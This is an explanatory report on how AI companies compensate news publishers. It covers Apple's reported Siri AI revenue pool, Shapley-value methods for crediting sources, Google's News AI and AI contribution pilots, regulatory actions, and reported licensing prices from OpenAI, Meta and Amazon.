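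To see how this divides the money, suppose someone asks why a chemical plant caught fire. The system retrieves three articles from a national newspaper, two from a broadcaster and one from the local paper. The model builds its answer from the local paper's article and one of the national newspaper's. Siri AI then links to one article from the national newspaper and one from the broadcaster. If every article counts equally, the publishers' shares are:

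| What Apple counts | National newspaper | Broadcaster | Local paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles retrieved | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Articles that shaped the answer | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Articles linked | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Retrieved articles are the easiest to count, but counting them rewards a publisher even when its article turns out to be useless. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) makes the same objection to charging AI companies for each page their crawlers copy. Links are visible to anyone, but they are a poor guide to what the model relied on. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) cites research showing that the source citations in AI search answers are often unreliable and easy to manipulate.

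Counting the articles that shaped the answer comes closest to what Apple is paying for, and one of Google's programmes pays publishers by judged contribution. A model doesn't keep a record of which article each sentence came from, so the company has to estimate each article's contribution. One test is to remove an article, generate the answer again and see how much worse it gets. This works badly when two articles contain the same information. Removing either one makes almost no difference, so both publishers get close to nothing, even though the answer would get much worse if both articles were removed.

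### The Shapley value

Researchers working on this problem mostly use the Shapley value, which comes from mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on dividing the gains from cooperation. For an AI answer, a source's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the answer's worth, over all the orders in which the system could have added the sources.

For example, an AI answer might draw on two articles, A and B, and be graded out of 10. It scores 8 with A alone, 6 with B alone, and 10 with both. If A is added first, it contributes 8 points and B contributes the remaining 2. If B is added first, it contributes 6 and A contributes 4. A's average contribution is 6 and B's is 4, so if the answer has earned 10 cents, A's publisher gets 6 cents and B's gets 4.

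If the two articles are duplicates, either one alone scores 10 and adding the other contributes nothing. Whichever comes first gets 10, so each averages 5 across the two possible orders. The removal test would give both zero.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to exactly the value of the answer, interchangeable sources get equal shares, a source that never adds anything gets nothing, and results for separate answers can be added together. The last condition is useful for a pool, because Apple could add up a publisher's values over a year and use the total in place of a count of uses. The answers still have to be graded, probably by another AI model chosen by the company that pays.

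### How far off are the simple counts?

Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the method on summaries of Amazon product reviews. They wrote two questions about each of 24 products and had the system retrieve the eight most relevant reviews for each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a summary from each of the 255 combinations of those reviews and graded each summary four times for how much of the important information it covered. The researchers used these grades to calculate exact Shapley values, which they compared with the results of two shortcuts that require less computation.

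Splitting the credit equally among the eight reviews gave shares that differed from the Shapley value by 158% on average. Splitting it by how closely each review matched the question reduced the difference to 32%. For example, one question was about the quality of a wireless controller, but one of the eight reviews mostly praised the fast shipping. That review's Shapley value was 0.17 points, while an equal split would have given it about 1.1.

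The 158% figure makes the equal split look worse than it was. The two shortcuts were off by almost the same amount, 0.33 and 0.34 points, when the average review was worth 1.08. Most of the gap between the percentages must therefore come from reviews that were worth very little, like the one about shipping. Equal splitting overpays weak sources by a large multiple, but the sums are often small. Product reviews are also much shorter and more alike than news articles, so the exact percentages probably wouldn't apply to Siri AI.

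The exact method cost about $1.30 a question, which is far too expensive to run on every answer. In the invented example above, an answer with five or six sources earns publishers about 11 cents, so Apple would spend more than ten times as much on dividing the money as it paid out. Ye and Yoganarasimhan calculate that a cheaper model would cut the cost by about 98%. They also suggest scoring a random sample of questions, which would be enough to estimate a publisher's share over a month. Their shortcut groups similar reviews and treats each group as one source. It was off by about 12% at 60% of the full cost, and by about 26% at 2% of the cost, which was still more accurate than either simple split.

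Patel and colleagues' method, MaxShapley, saves more computation by not rewriting the answer at all. It uses a model to break the finished answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point. If one source supports a point at 0.9 and another at 0.6, they share credit for the first 0.6 and the stronger source gets the remaining 0.3. The researchers tested MaxShapley on 295 questions, each with six candidate sources that two people had marked as relevant or not. It agreed closely with the human markings while using less than 6% of the computation of the exact method. On the messiest of the three sets of questions, its ranking of the sources matched the exact method's only moderately.

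Two of their other results are more worrying for publishers who might be paid this way. When a model graded whole answers, as the exact method requires, it gave average grades of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that meant the same thing to a human reader. The order of the sources also affected the credit. In a test on 30 questions, the method identified the relevant sources noticeably better when they were listed first. Patel and colleagues shuffled the sources to deal with this, and MaxShapley avoids grading whole answers, but a publisher would want to know whether Apple had taken similar precautions.

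These methods also treat a second report of the same fact as mostly redundant, but a newsroom that independently confirms a story has done something valuable. Patel and colleagues leave the question of paying for confirmation to future work.

### Who gets paid when everyone has the story?

Duplication is a much bigger issue in news than in product reviews, especially for the Associated Press. Suppose AP reports a court ruling and 20 newspapers republish the story. If Siri AI retrieves one newspaper's copy and Apple counts articles, that newspaper gets the credit and AP gets none. If the newspaper isn't an Apple partner, perhaps nobody gets paid. Apple could avoid this by taking AP's stories from a direct feed, or by recognizing AP's text wherever it appears. It would then have to choose between paying AP for the whole use and splitting the payment equally among all 21 outlets, which would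 leave AP with less than 5%.

*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this choice matters. Eight of its 15 authors work at Microsoft, which runs its own marketplace for publishers' content. The researchers used a language model to break news articles into single facts and pieces of commentary, merged those with the same meaning, and recorded who had published each and when. They then examined answers to 1,974 real search queries about the war between Iran and the United States, all from one hour on 28 June 2026.

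On average, an item cited in an answer had appeared in articles from 22 publishers. The average was 35 for facts and about 6 for commentary. Mobius and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the credit for an item: equally among everyone who had published it, entirely to whoever published it first, or according to how indispensable each publisher was to a complete answer. All three are Shapley values, but each makes a different assumption about what makes a source valuable, so choosing the Shapley value does not by itself determine which division is fair.

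| Rule | Share going to established news publishers | Share going to the 50 best-paid publishers | Publishers that get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 42% | 50% | 0% |
| First to publish | 46–50% | 69% | 35% |
| Indispensable | 50% | 64% | 12% |

Even when the share going to established publishers as a group changes by only a few percentage points, the payment to one of them can change greatly. One broadcaster or newspaper, which Mobius and colleagues don't name, received 0.62% under the equal split and 4.70% under the first-to-publish rule. In a $100 million pool, those shares would be $620,000 and $4.7 million.

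The first-to-publish rule would be the natural way to credit AP if the timestamps were reliable, but only a third of the established publishers' pages carried an exact time. Under this rule, a specialized information site rose from 95th place to fourth. Mobius and colleagues doubt that it broke the stories and believe it rose because of how its publication times sorted. Publishing first also isn't quite the same as having done the reporting, because two newsrooms can work on a story separately and publish an hour apart. The data can't distinguish this from copying.

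The established publishers' gain from the first-to-publish rule went entirely to American outlets. The share going to established outlets from other countries fell slightly, from 21.8% to 20.9%. This may not be a general pattern, because the articles covered one American story and came from a search product aimed at the US. But nine of the 21 publishers on Apple's list are outside the US and would want to see similar figures before agreeing to such a rule.

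Apple would have to look beyond the articles behind one answer to apply any of these rules properly. Within that small set, 86% of the items seemed to come from a single publisher, and the three rules paid almost the same amounts. To tell that AP had the story first, Apple would need a record of what many publishers had printed, including publishers it doesn't pay.

### Apple News+ as a precedent

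Apple has paid publishers from a pool for years. Shortly before it launched Apple News+ in 2019, at about $10 a month, Digiday's *‘Bundles always dilute the brand’* reported that Apple would keep half of the subscription money and divide the other half among publishers by how long subscribers spent reading each one. Those terms seem to have lasted, since Brooker (2026), in *Apple News revenue helped BBC Science Focus double size of team*, describes the same split of the British fee, now £12.99 a month. Apple also pools half of the income from ads that appear between articles and allocates it by reading time, according to its *Generate revenue* page for publishers.

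Brooker gives an estimate of 1.7 million British subscribers. If all of them paid full price, the publishers' half would be about £11 million a month, or more than £130 million a year. The real figure is probably lower, since some subscribers will be on free trials or discounted bundles. Even so, the British pool for Apple News+ might be as large as the low end of what Apple was reportedly considering for Siri AI worldwide.

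The reports don't make clear whether Apple puts all the subscription money into one pot or divides each subscriber's fee separately. If a subscriber reads only one magazine, for ten minutes a month, separate division would give that magazine the whole £6.50. A single pot would give it only a few pence, because heavy readers would account for most of the minutes. Small magazines with loyal readers would much prefer separate division.

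Nine months after Apple News+ launched, MacRumors (2019) relayed a Digiday report that the service was having little effect on most publishers' finances. By May 2024, executives at Condé Nast, Hearst, Vox, Penske Media and Time were telling the news site Semafor that it had become a substantial source of revenue. Time put its income from Apple News at seven figures a year. The Daily Beast was on course for $3–4 million that year, according to Semafor reporting relayed by the media-business newsletter Flashes & Flames. The Atlantic's chief growth officer later told Digiday that Apple was by far its most valuable syndication partner, but wouldn't give a figure.

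Another estimate, for The Telegraph, is up to 4% of its £260 million revenue, or about £10 million. This is weaker evidence because Flashes & Flames attributes it to an unnamed would-be buyer of the company.

BBC Science Focus, a magazine that Our Media publishes under licence from the BBC, may be the most dependent on Apple News. Brooker reports that it gets 45% of its digital revenue from Apple News, or about a third of its total revenue. Its full-time editorial staff grew from six to 11 in four years, and its editor credits Apple News with much of that growth.

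Publishers that rely on advertising in the free Apple News app have done worse. An executive at a large news publisher told Digiday's *Media Briefing* in 2025 that the income was "shockingly abysmal", in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The Guardian's US edition earned seven figures from Apple News, just under 10% of its revenue. One of its senior executives considered this far too little for the amount people read there, and said that Apple News+ publishers had better terms.

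These figures probably overstate what a typical publisher earns, because companies that do well are more willing to disclose their earnings. They do show that an Apple pool can become a serious source of income after a slow start. The Apple News+ pool grows with each new subscriber, but nothing reported about the Siri AI pool suggests that it grows with the number of users. Reading time is also easier to measure than a contribution to an AI answer. Apple can time how long someone spends on an article, but Siri AI's users may never open one.

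### What a pool encourages, and possible remedies

One advantage of a pool over a per-use rate is that, once Apple has set the money aside, using another licensed article doesn't increase what it pays. Apple therefore has no reason to steer Siri AI towards free sources. It also saves nothing by undercounting, as long as it pays out the full sum, whereas with a fixed price per use it would save money on every use it failed to count.

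The incentives for publishers are less healthy. A publisher can raise its share by producing more articles that Siri AI is likely to retrieve, and rewriting someone else's story costs very little. With invented costs of $50 for a rewrite and $200,000 for an investigation, the rewrite pays for itself after 2,500 uses at 2 cents each, and the investigation after 10 million. If 19 other publishers repeat the investigation's findings and Apple splits the credit equally among all 20, the investigation needs 200 million uses to pay for itself, as many as the newspaper in the worked example gets in a year for everything it publishes. If every partner doubles its output, their costs rise but the pool stays the same size.

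Mobius and colleagues found signs of both problems in their data. The outlets that published most earned most under the equal split. When the researchers gave extra weight to publishers with several articles containing the same fact, publishers' shares shifted by several percentage points, an effect they call a form of volume subsidy. The equal split also favours commentary over reporting. Established publishers received 48% of the payments for commentary but 38% of those for facts, because other outlets copy facts much more than opinions.

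Payment by use may also change what publishers write about. BBC Science Focus moved towards health and popular products because those subjects do well on Apple News. Its editor told Brooker that far more people want to read about losing weight than about black holes. The change was probably sensible for a magazine with six editorial staff. A local newspaper might similarly publish fewer reports on the town council, because few people will ask Siri AI about the council.

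A minimum guarantee would help most with this. If Apple guaranteed each partner $2 million a year, a publisher with 0.5% of the uses would receive that instead of $500,000. The contract would have to specify where the other $1.5 million comes from. If it comes out of the same pool, the publishers used more often would be paying for the guarantee, and they may object.

Apple could reward volume less by counting each fact only once per publisher in each answer, however many articles contain it. It could also give the first publisher of a fact more credit than the others, but not all of it. When the first publisher got all the credit in Mobius and colleagues' test, more than a third of contributing publishers received nothing, and those publishers would have no reason to take part. With a separate pool for local news, small papers would not have to compete with CNN.

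Publishers and AI companies are likely to disagree about how much of the method to reveal. Ye and Yoganarasimhan note that companies keep their retrieval systems secret partly to stop publishers from gaming them, and the risk of gaming would increase once money depended on the results. Mobius and colleagues argue that publishers must be able to inspect the records that determine their pay. Apple could partly address both concerns by showing each publisher which of its facts Siri AI had used, and who else had them, while keeping the retrieval system private.

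None of these changes would increase the pool. For it to grow, publishers would need a clause that raises it when Siri AI gives more news answers or Apple signs new partners. In the worked example, raising the pool from $100 million to $133 million would keep the newspaper's payment at $4 million after its share fell to 3%.

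## How do Google's two paid programmes for publishers work?

Google runs two experimental programmes that pay publishers when its AI products use their work, and news reports often mix them up. In the News AI pilot, news publishers sign contracts that give Google extra rights to their articles, mainly for new features in Google News, its news site and app. In the AI contribution pilot, Google pays many kinds of websites after using their pages, if it judges that the pages contributed significantly to an AI-written answer.

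The two programmes are easy to confuse because their terms are similar. The News AI pilot produces "article overviews", which are summaries in Google News. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, belong to the AI contribution pilot. *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, a June 2026 post by Google vice president Erickson, covers both programmes under one heading and gives a name only to the News AI pilot.

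### The News AI pilot

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Google hoped to start a licensing pilot with about 20 national news organizations, according to PYMNTS's *Google Wants to Recruit News Outlets for AI Licensing Project*. Google announced the programme on 10 December. In *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, Stein and Zaidi (2025) named nine of the first publishers: The Guardian, Der Spiegel and El País in Europe; The Washington Post and the Washington Examiner in the United States; Infobae and Folha de S. Paulo in Latin America; and The Times of India and Kompas in Asia.

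The programme had more than 200 publications by June 2026 and passed 400 on 15 October, when Google published *400 publications are now partnering with us* (2026). Reuters' *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026) lists CNN, Axios and the Financial Times among the newcomers. The Japanese article *グーグルのNews AIパイロット、提携パブリッシャーが400社超に拡大 地域メディアもライセンス対象へ* (久遠, 2026) also lists Forbes and local titles. Its headline gives the total as more than 400 companies, but Google's figure is for publications. One group with 200 local papers would make up half of that figure, so the number of contracts may be much smaller.

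Publishers give Google what it calls extended display rights, which presumably let it show more of an article than the headline and short extract in search results. They also deliver articles through an API, a direct connection between two computer systems. An API can send Google the full text of a story as soon as the newsroom publishes it, including text that a paywall would hide from a crawler.

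Google is using this material to test article overviews, which appear on a participating publication's own page in Google News and are meant to give readers some context before they click, and audio briefings for people who would rather listen. Stein and Zaidi promised attribution and links in both. 石井 (2026) reports in *Google ニュース「News AI pilot program」世界400以上のメディアに拡大* that ten months later these were still the only two features in testing, and that listeners can customize the briefings.

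Google confirms that it pays publishers but does not disclose how much. Ponsford (2025) noted in *Google announces AI deals with publishers* that the December announcement avoided the word "licensing", unlike OpenAI's and Microsoft's earlier deals. Google was more direct by October, when it acknowledged paying for the delivery of content and for using it to develop new AI features, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026). "Developing" could mean designing an audio briefing or training a model on the articles.

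The best available figures are from Britain, where Ponsford reported in August that the deals run for two years and that The Guardian and the Financial Times had already signed, each earning single-figure millions a year. Reuters counted the Financial Times among October's newcomers, but it may only have agreed to be named then. Neither account suggests that the fee rises when more people read the overviews or hear the briefings. The payment therefore looks like a flat fee, although the contracts are secret and could include a variable part.

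### The rights Google reportedly wants in return

Google may be buying much more than two experiments with summaries and audio, which seem like a small return for millions of pounds a year.

On 25 June 2026 The Information reported that Google was taking a tough line with publishers over the pilot. Google was reportedly offering to promote them in article overviews in both Google News and Gemini, its AI chatbot, a wider offer than the one announced in December. In exchange it wanted broad rights to use their content, possibly including the right to train its models on it. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026) relays these details and attributes them to one unnamed source. It also relays the threat that publishers that refused would eventually lose the annual fee they received for appearing in Google News, because Google planned to end that older programme.

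Google launched the older programme, Google News Showcase, in 2020 and promised publishers $1 billion over three years for supplying selected articles to a section of Google News. According to Ponsford, national publishers and larger regional groups in Britain got £1 million or more a year for something they had previously let Google do for free. Many in the industry see Showcase as a way to buy goodwill and head off laws that would force Google to pay for news.

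Some publishers would find the fee very hard to give up. Agência Pública's *Renting your enemy* (2025) quotes the head of a Latin American outlet that got about 40% of its revenue from Showcase. He had signed the contract without reading all of it, because it was in English, which he couldn't read. Jason Kint, who runs Digital Content Next, a US trade body for online publishers, told Ponsford that larger publishers would probably have to lay off journalists if they lost Showcase money they had included in their annual budgets.

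A Google spokesperson replied in June that the company had been expanding its partnerships through the News AI pilot as people's news preferences changed, and was working with many publishers to explore how AI could "drive more engaged audiences". The reply did not address the threat. When Ponsford asked in August whether AI deals were replacing Showcase, Google said that it was still renewing Showcase agreements and that the programme had 2,800 participating publications in 33 countries.

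That answer suggests Showcase wasn't about to close, but doesn't rule out a gradual end. Google could renew some contracts for a year while steering other publishers towards the new programme. Kint supported the link between the two programmes when he told Ponsford that Google was offering the AI deals to all of its Showcase partners in Britain. He is a longstanding critic of Google and so not a neutral source, but his job involves talking to publishers about such offers.

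According to Ponsford's sources, the "broad rights" in the British deals let Google use content for training, for grounding (fetching articles to support an answer) and for AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of Google Search. The terms are take-it-or-leave-it, and they include non-disclosure agreements and clauses in which the publisher promises not to sue. One source close to Google called them "no-sue deals" that had no product value and would therefore not last. Another publisher said Google was at least trying to put its copying on a legal footing, while other AI companies took content without permission.

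Google pays for training rights even though it maintains that it doesn't need them. Roxanne Carter, its head of public policy for copyright, told the UK parliament that training on openly available pages is statistical analysis rather than copying, as Digiday reported. But a court could disagree, and a publisher's promise not to sue protects Google if one does. The contracts can also include articles behind a paywall, which Carter's argument doesn't cover.

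A publisher that signs may be able to leave before the two years are up. One large British publisher that planned to accept told Ponsford it could leave with 90 days' notice. Leaving would stop the payments and any future deliveries, but Google would probably keep whatever its models had already learned.

### The AI contribution pilot

Google's AI contribution pilot works without a large negotiated contract. The most detailed account of it is *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026), an article in Digiday.

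Google approaches a publisher, and if the publisher opts in, an extra "AI contribution" panel appears in its Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. As far as the article shows, the publisher doesn't have to deliver anything new. When someone asks Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode a question, Google's system draws on web pages to answer it. If Google judges that the publisher's content "significantly" contributed, it adds money to the publisher's earnings. The panel shows a single monthly total, with some history, but doesn't explain in detail how Google calculated it.

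The word "significantly" means this is not the same as paying for every use. For example, someone might ask how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the system might retrieve six pages. Four give the same advice about cold water and vinegar, one explains why hot water sets the stain, and one mentions carpets in passing. If Google paid for every page retrieved, all six publishers would earn something. If it paid only for significant use, perhaps only the page about hot water would earn anything, because each of the four similar pages may seem unnecessary, as duplicate articles do under the removal test.

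Google's control over that judgement matters more than it would with a fixed pool like the one Apple reportedly uses. No report describes a fixed sum behind the AI contribution pilot, and without one, Google would pay less every time it decided that a page had not contributed enough.

The programme is small. Davies and Guaglione report that Google had approached at least dozens of publishers by September, but they could not confirm the exact number. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* puts the number being paid at roughly 100, citing people familiar with the tests. Small and medium-sized publishers have been keener than large ones, and the programme now extends well beyond news. An unpredictable monthly payment has less appeal for a large newspaper group that may be able to negotiate millions a year through the News AI pilot. A recipe site with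 no contract offers gets extra income from work it has already done.

Publishers mainly complain that they can't see how Google calculates the payments. One person described the system to Davies and Guaglione as "quite black box". A publisher whose earnings drop from $900 to $400 can't tell whether people asked fewer questions on its subjects, a rival's pages got better, or Google changed the test. It can't dispute the figure either, because it doesn't know which answers Google counted. Some critics see the programme as legal cover that would let Google tell courts and regulators it pays for content while paying very little.

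Google defends this as an early pilot for learning how best to reward high-quality content, and says the payments come on top of the traffic and tools it already gives publishers. That is a reasonable excuse for changing the formula but a weaker one for hiding it, since publishers could help find its mistakes if they saw which pages had earned money. Google could disclose results for each page and still keep the formula private to prevent gaming.

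Publishers may soon be able to estimate what they earn each time a page appears in Google's AI search features. In June Google began adding separate reports to Search Console that show how often a site's pages appear in these features, which pages appear, and in which countries. For example, if a site earned $500 in a month when its pages appeared 100,000 times, it would have earned half a cent per appearance. The estimate would be crude, because a page can appear without contributing significantly to an answer, and because the earnings also include answers in the Gemini app, which the new reports don't cover. Still, a publisher could ask Google about a sudden change in the ratio.

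It is unclear how far Google intends to take this kind of payment. In a policy paper reported by Press Gazette, Google describes the pilot as one of several experiments, but says deals for "specialised, non-public content" are the most likely to last. Most news on the open web is neither specialised nor non-public, so a publisher might reasonably conclude that Google would rather pay for content it can't already access.

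### Live news for the Gemini app

Google has also signed separate agreements for current news in the Gemini app, which most closely match what Apple has bought for Siri AI. In January 2025 the Associated Press agreed to supply a feed of real-time information to improve Gemini's answers, according to Silicon Republic's *Google signs deal with Associated Press for Gemini news content* (2025). Neither side disclosed the price. By December Google had similar arrangements with Estadão in Brazil and with the news agencies Antara in Indonesia and Yonhap in South Korea. It later signed its first known AI deal with an Australian publisher, the Australian Associated Press, on undisclosed terms, according to Capital Brief's *Google strikes AI deal with AAP as chair departs*.

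Four of these five partners are news agencies. An agency covers a whole country quickly and already sends its stories to customers by feed, so one contract gives Gemini a lot of current news. A feed also avoids confusion over who gets credit for republished agency stories.

Google also pays more than 5,500 European publications to display their content in Search under a separate programme, Extended News Previews. The programme is not an AI deal, but Erickson writes that it includes Search's AI features. Many European publishers may therefore already receive some money connected with AI Overviews without having joined either pilot.

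### The €40 million Mediahuis deal

The largest reported sum also falls outside both pilots. On 17 November 2026 the Belgian investigative site Apache reported that Google had agreed to pay €40 million to Mediahuis, the newspaper group that owns De Standaard and Het Nieuwsblad. Cochez (2026), in *Mediahuis ontving via geheime deal 40 miljoen euro van Google*, based the report on an internal Mediahuis policy document and wrote that the money was meant to compensate for copyright breaches by AI bots.

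DaarDaar's French translation of the article, *Le groupe de presse Mediahuis a secrètement conclu un deal*, reports that Google is to pay the €40 million over three years, or about €13.3 million a year. The arrangement began on 19 December 2024, almost a year before Google announced the News AI pilot. In return, Mediahuis agreed to launch News Showcase in Belgium and the Netherlands. In Belgium, Showcase lets people with a Google account read a selection of articles from four Mediahuis dailies for free. The contract includes a confidentiality clause. According to the document, Google made comparable deals with other publishers, above all DPG Media, the owner of Het Laatste Nieuws, for a similar sum.

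Mediahuis officially responded that the €40 million pays only for the use of its journalism in News Showcase. Six days after the first article, Cochez (2026) replied in *Mediahuis doet waarheid over deal met Google geweld aan* that this claim contradicted the internal document.

The companies' announcements at the time fit Mediahuis's version. Belga's *Flemish publishers reach licensing deal with Google for news articles* describes an agreement covering Showcase that also included DPG Media and a third publisher, Roularta. When Google launched Showcase in the Netherlands, the head of Mediahuis's Dutch business called it a "product deal". But companies bound by a confidentiality clause would be unlikely to announce a settlement over AI.

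The size of the payment doesn't show which account is right. It is far above the £1 million that Ponsford gives as the starting point for a British national publisher, but Mediahuis has many titles in two countries. Both accounts could be partly right. The contract may mention only Showcase, while the managers who approved it understood Google to be paying to avoid a dispute over AI. An internal policy document is good evidence of what those managers thought, but only the contract would show whether Mediahuis had given Google any AI rights or dropped any legal claims.

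The secrecy was awkward for Mediahuis because its chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, had been publicly complaining about technology companies. In a television interview shortly before the revelation, he partly blamed unfair competition from AI for 35 planned job cuts and did not mention the deal. *Vlaamse Vereniging voor Journalisten eist transparantie over deals* (Claessens, 2026) reports that on 27 November the Flemish journalists' association called on Mediahuis and DPG Media to be open about such agreements, arguing that large media companies can't set aside their responsibility to society in secret contracts. The agreements matter to Belgian journalists because theirs is some of the work Google is paying for.

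### Competition authorities and the June 2026 controls

Google pays some publishers, but its AI features can draw on nearly every site that allows Google Search to list it. For most of AI Overviews' existence, a publisher could not keep its articles out of them without also losing visibility in ordinary search results, a loss few news sites could accept. By December 2025 the European Union was investigating whether Google was abusing a monopoly by tying the two together, according to Ponsford's report on the launch of the News AI pilot.

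The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), acted first. In June 2026 it ordered Google to let publishers refuse AI uses of their content without being penalized in ordinary search. Ponsford describes the order as applying to the training of Google's AI products. *UK Regulator Mandates Google AI Opt-Out For Publishers*, from Improve the News, which collects opposing views of news stories, describes it as covering AI features in search. It also says Google has nine months to comply, which would put the deadline around March 2027.

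Google announced new controls the same month, which *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes. A switch in Search Console lets a site's owner decide whether Google can show the site's pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode and use them to ground answers there. Google promises not to use the choice as a ranking signal in the rest of Search. It began by testing the switch with some British site owners and planned to extend it worldwide later.

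Google's older control, Google-Extended, lets a site refuse the use of its content for training future Gemini models and for grounding answers in the Gemini app. A publisher that wants to stay out of Gemini and Google's AI search features needs both the switch and Google-Extended.

Opting out also has drawbacks, even if Google keeps its promise about rankings. A site that opts out gets no visitors from AI Overviews, which Google says has more than 2.5 billion monthly users, or from AI Mode, which it says has more than a billion. The AI answer will still appear above the search results, but it will be based on another site's article. A publisher in the AI contribution pilot would presumably lose most of its earnings from that programme, since Google can't pay for contributions it is no longer allowed to use.

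The News AI pilot could weaken the British order in another way. If a contract grants Google training and grounding rights for two years, the publisher has sold the permissions that the CMA had just enabled it to withhold. Ponsford warns that the order could become largely irrelevant if most British publishers sign. Kint sees the same tactic as in 2020, when Google offered Showcase money as governments were preparing to make it pay for news. A more favourable reading is that the right to refuse lets publishers ask for a better price, and that those who sell it are paid for it rather than having it ignored.

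### Where the cases stand

The EU investigation was still open at the end of October 2026. Over the summer, the European Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out that Google announced in June (Reuters, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). Answers were due by 28 August and may decide whether the Commission accepts the opt-out as a sufficient remedy (Stanciuc, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, 2026).

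At the end of October, a coalition of French media publishers complained to the Commission about AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to *Google AI Overview* (Burnod, 2026). *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the coalition consists of five groups and submitted evidence gathered since AI Overviews launched in France on 22 July. The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, far more than Google is known to pay publishers.

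*French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August a French press association asked France's competition authority to make Google pay publishers for AI Overviews, following a July ruling against Meta. An opt-out protects publishers that can manage without AI search, but an order to pay would also help those that can't. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, is also investigating Google. A lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* expects that case to examine how Google displays, credits and makes money from journalism. Google has said that it supports the CMA's aims of fairness and publisher choice.

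In a separate copyright case at the EU's Court of Justice, an adviser to the court concluded on 3 November that Gemini may infringe news publishers' rights, depending heavily on how it gathers and presents information, as Villamedia's *Advies EU-hof* (2026) reported. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, but if they agree with it, a promise not to sue will be worth more to Google, and publishers that have already given one may feel they were paid too little.

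### Apple's deals and Google's programmes compared

A publisher can take money from both Apple and Google. CNN, Axios, The Guardian and The Washington Post are on Apple's list and in Google's News AI pilot, and the Associated Press supplies both Siri AI and Gemini. The Apple column below covers only the deals announced on 30 November.

| | Apple's Siri AI deals | Google's News AI pilot | Google's AI contribution pilot |
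|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | More than 20 news organizations, some with hundreds of titles | More than 400 news publications | Roughly 100 digital publishers, including many outside news |
| What is licensed | Past and current reporting for Siri AI's answers; training rights unknown | Extra display rights and direct delivery for Google News features; in Britain, reportedly also training, grounding and AI Mode | Use of web pages to ground answers in Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode |
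| Basis of payment | Reportedly a share of a pool, according to use | Undisclosed; apparently a flat fee, reportedly single-figure millions a year for The Guardian and the Financial Times | Google's judgement that content contributed significantly to an answer |
| What publishers can see | Unknown | Unknown | A monthly total in Search Console, without the calculation |
| Right to leave | Unknown | 90 days' notice, according to one British publisher | At any time |

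## What do OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and others pay for news?

AI companies other than Apple and Google reportedly pay large news publishers about $3 million to $50 million a year each. Most of these prices come from unnamed sources, and most deals have no public price. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a running list of more than 40 deals kept by a public relations trade site, includes a dollar figure for only about one in five.

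### Deals with a reported price

The Wall Street Journal reported the three largest sums in the table below. The US advertising trade magazine Adweek, the Indian trade outlet E4m and The Information reported most of the others.

| Deal | Date and length | Reported total | Per year | What it covers | Who reported the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–News Corp | May 2024, five years | More than $250 million, partly in credits | About $50 million | Current and archived articles, for answers and training | The Wall Street Journal |
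| Meta–News Corp | March 2026, at least three years | Up to $150 million for the first three years | Up to $50 million | US and UK content: new reporting for answers, archives for training | The Wall Street Journal |
| Amazon–The New York Times | May 2025, several years | Unknown | $20–25 million | The Times, NYT Cooking and The Athletic, for Alexa, the shopping assistant Rufus and Amazon's AI models | The Wall Street Journal |
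| OpenAI–Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) | May 2024, length unknown | Unknown | At least $16 million | Magazines and lifestyle sites | Adweek |
| OpenAI–Axel Springer | December 2023, three years | About $39 million | About $13 million | Politico, Business Insider, Bild, Welt and others, for answers and training | The Information and others |
| OpenAI–Financial Times | April 2024, several years | Unknown | $5–10 million | Archive and current reporting | Unclear |
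| OpenAI–Bennett, Coleman (The Times of India) | September 2026, length unknown | Unknown | About $5 million | Unknown | E4m |
| OpenAI–Indian Express Group | September 2026, length unknown | Unknown | About $3 million | Unknown | E4m |

Using the midpoint of each range, these eight deals average about $21 million a year, or about $11 million without News Corp's two contracts. Most publishers probably get less than that, because reporters have more reason to find out the price of a large contract than a small one. Everything-PR cites a Press Gazette report that OpenAI was offering news organizations $1–5 million a year in 2024. It also lists reported "six-figure" deals that 17 publishers, including the Associated Press and The Washington Post, signed with Snowflake in June 2026. Snowflake is a data company whose corporate customers use the articles in their own AI systems.

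### Why $50 million a year may not be $50 million in cash

OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) lists the newspapers in the deal but gives no price. The Wall Street Journal reported a price and said the payments would take "the form of cash and credits for use of OpenAI technology", according to The Verge Today. Neither company has disclosed how much is cash.

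The split between cash and credits matters because a credit costs OpenAI only what it spends running its models. To News Corp, a credit is worth no more than it would otherwise have paid for the same service. If credits hypothetically made up a fifth of the total, News Corp would get about $40 million a year in cash. Smaller publishers have accepted credits too. Village Media, a Canadian local news company, gets funding, credits and technical support from OpenAI, though Everything-PR gives no cash figure for the deal.

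Roush (2026), in *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal*, quotes the Journal's report that Meta will pay "up to $50 million a year". The Journal's passage doesn't give a minimum. Meta might pay a smaller guaranteed sum and add to it if people use the articles a lot, or the full amount might depend on News Corp supplying certain material. Everything-PR gives the total as "$150 million or more", but three years at up to $50 million a year can't come to more than $150 million. The total could be higher only if the contract runs longer.

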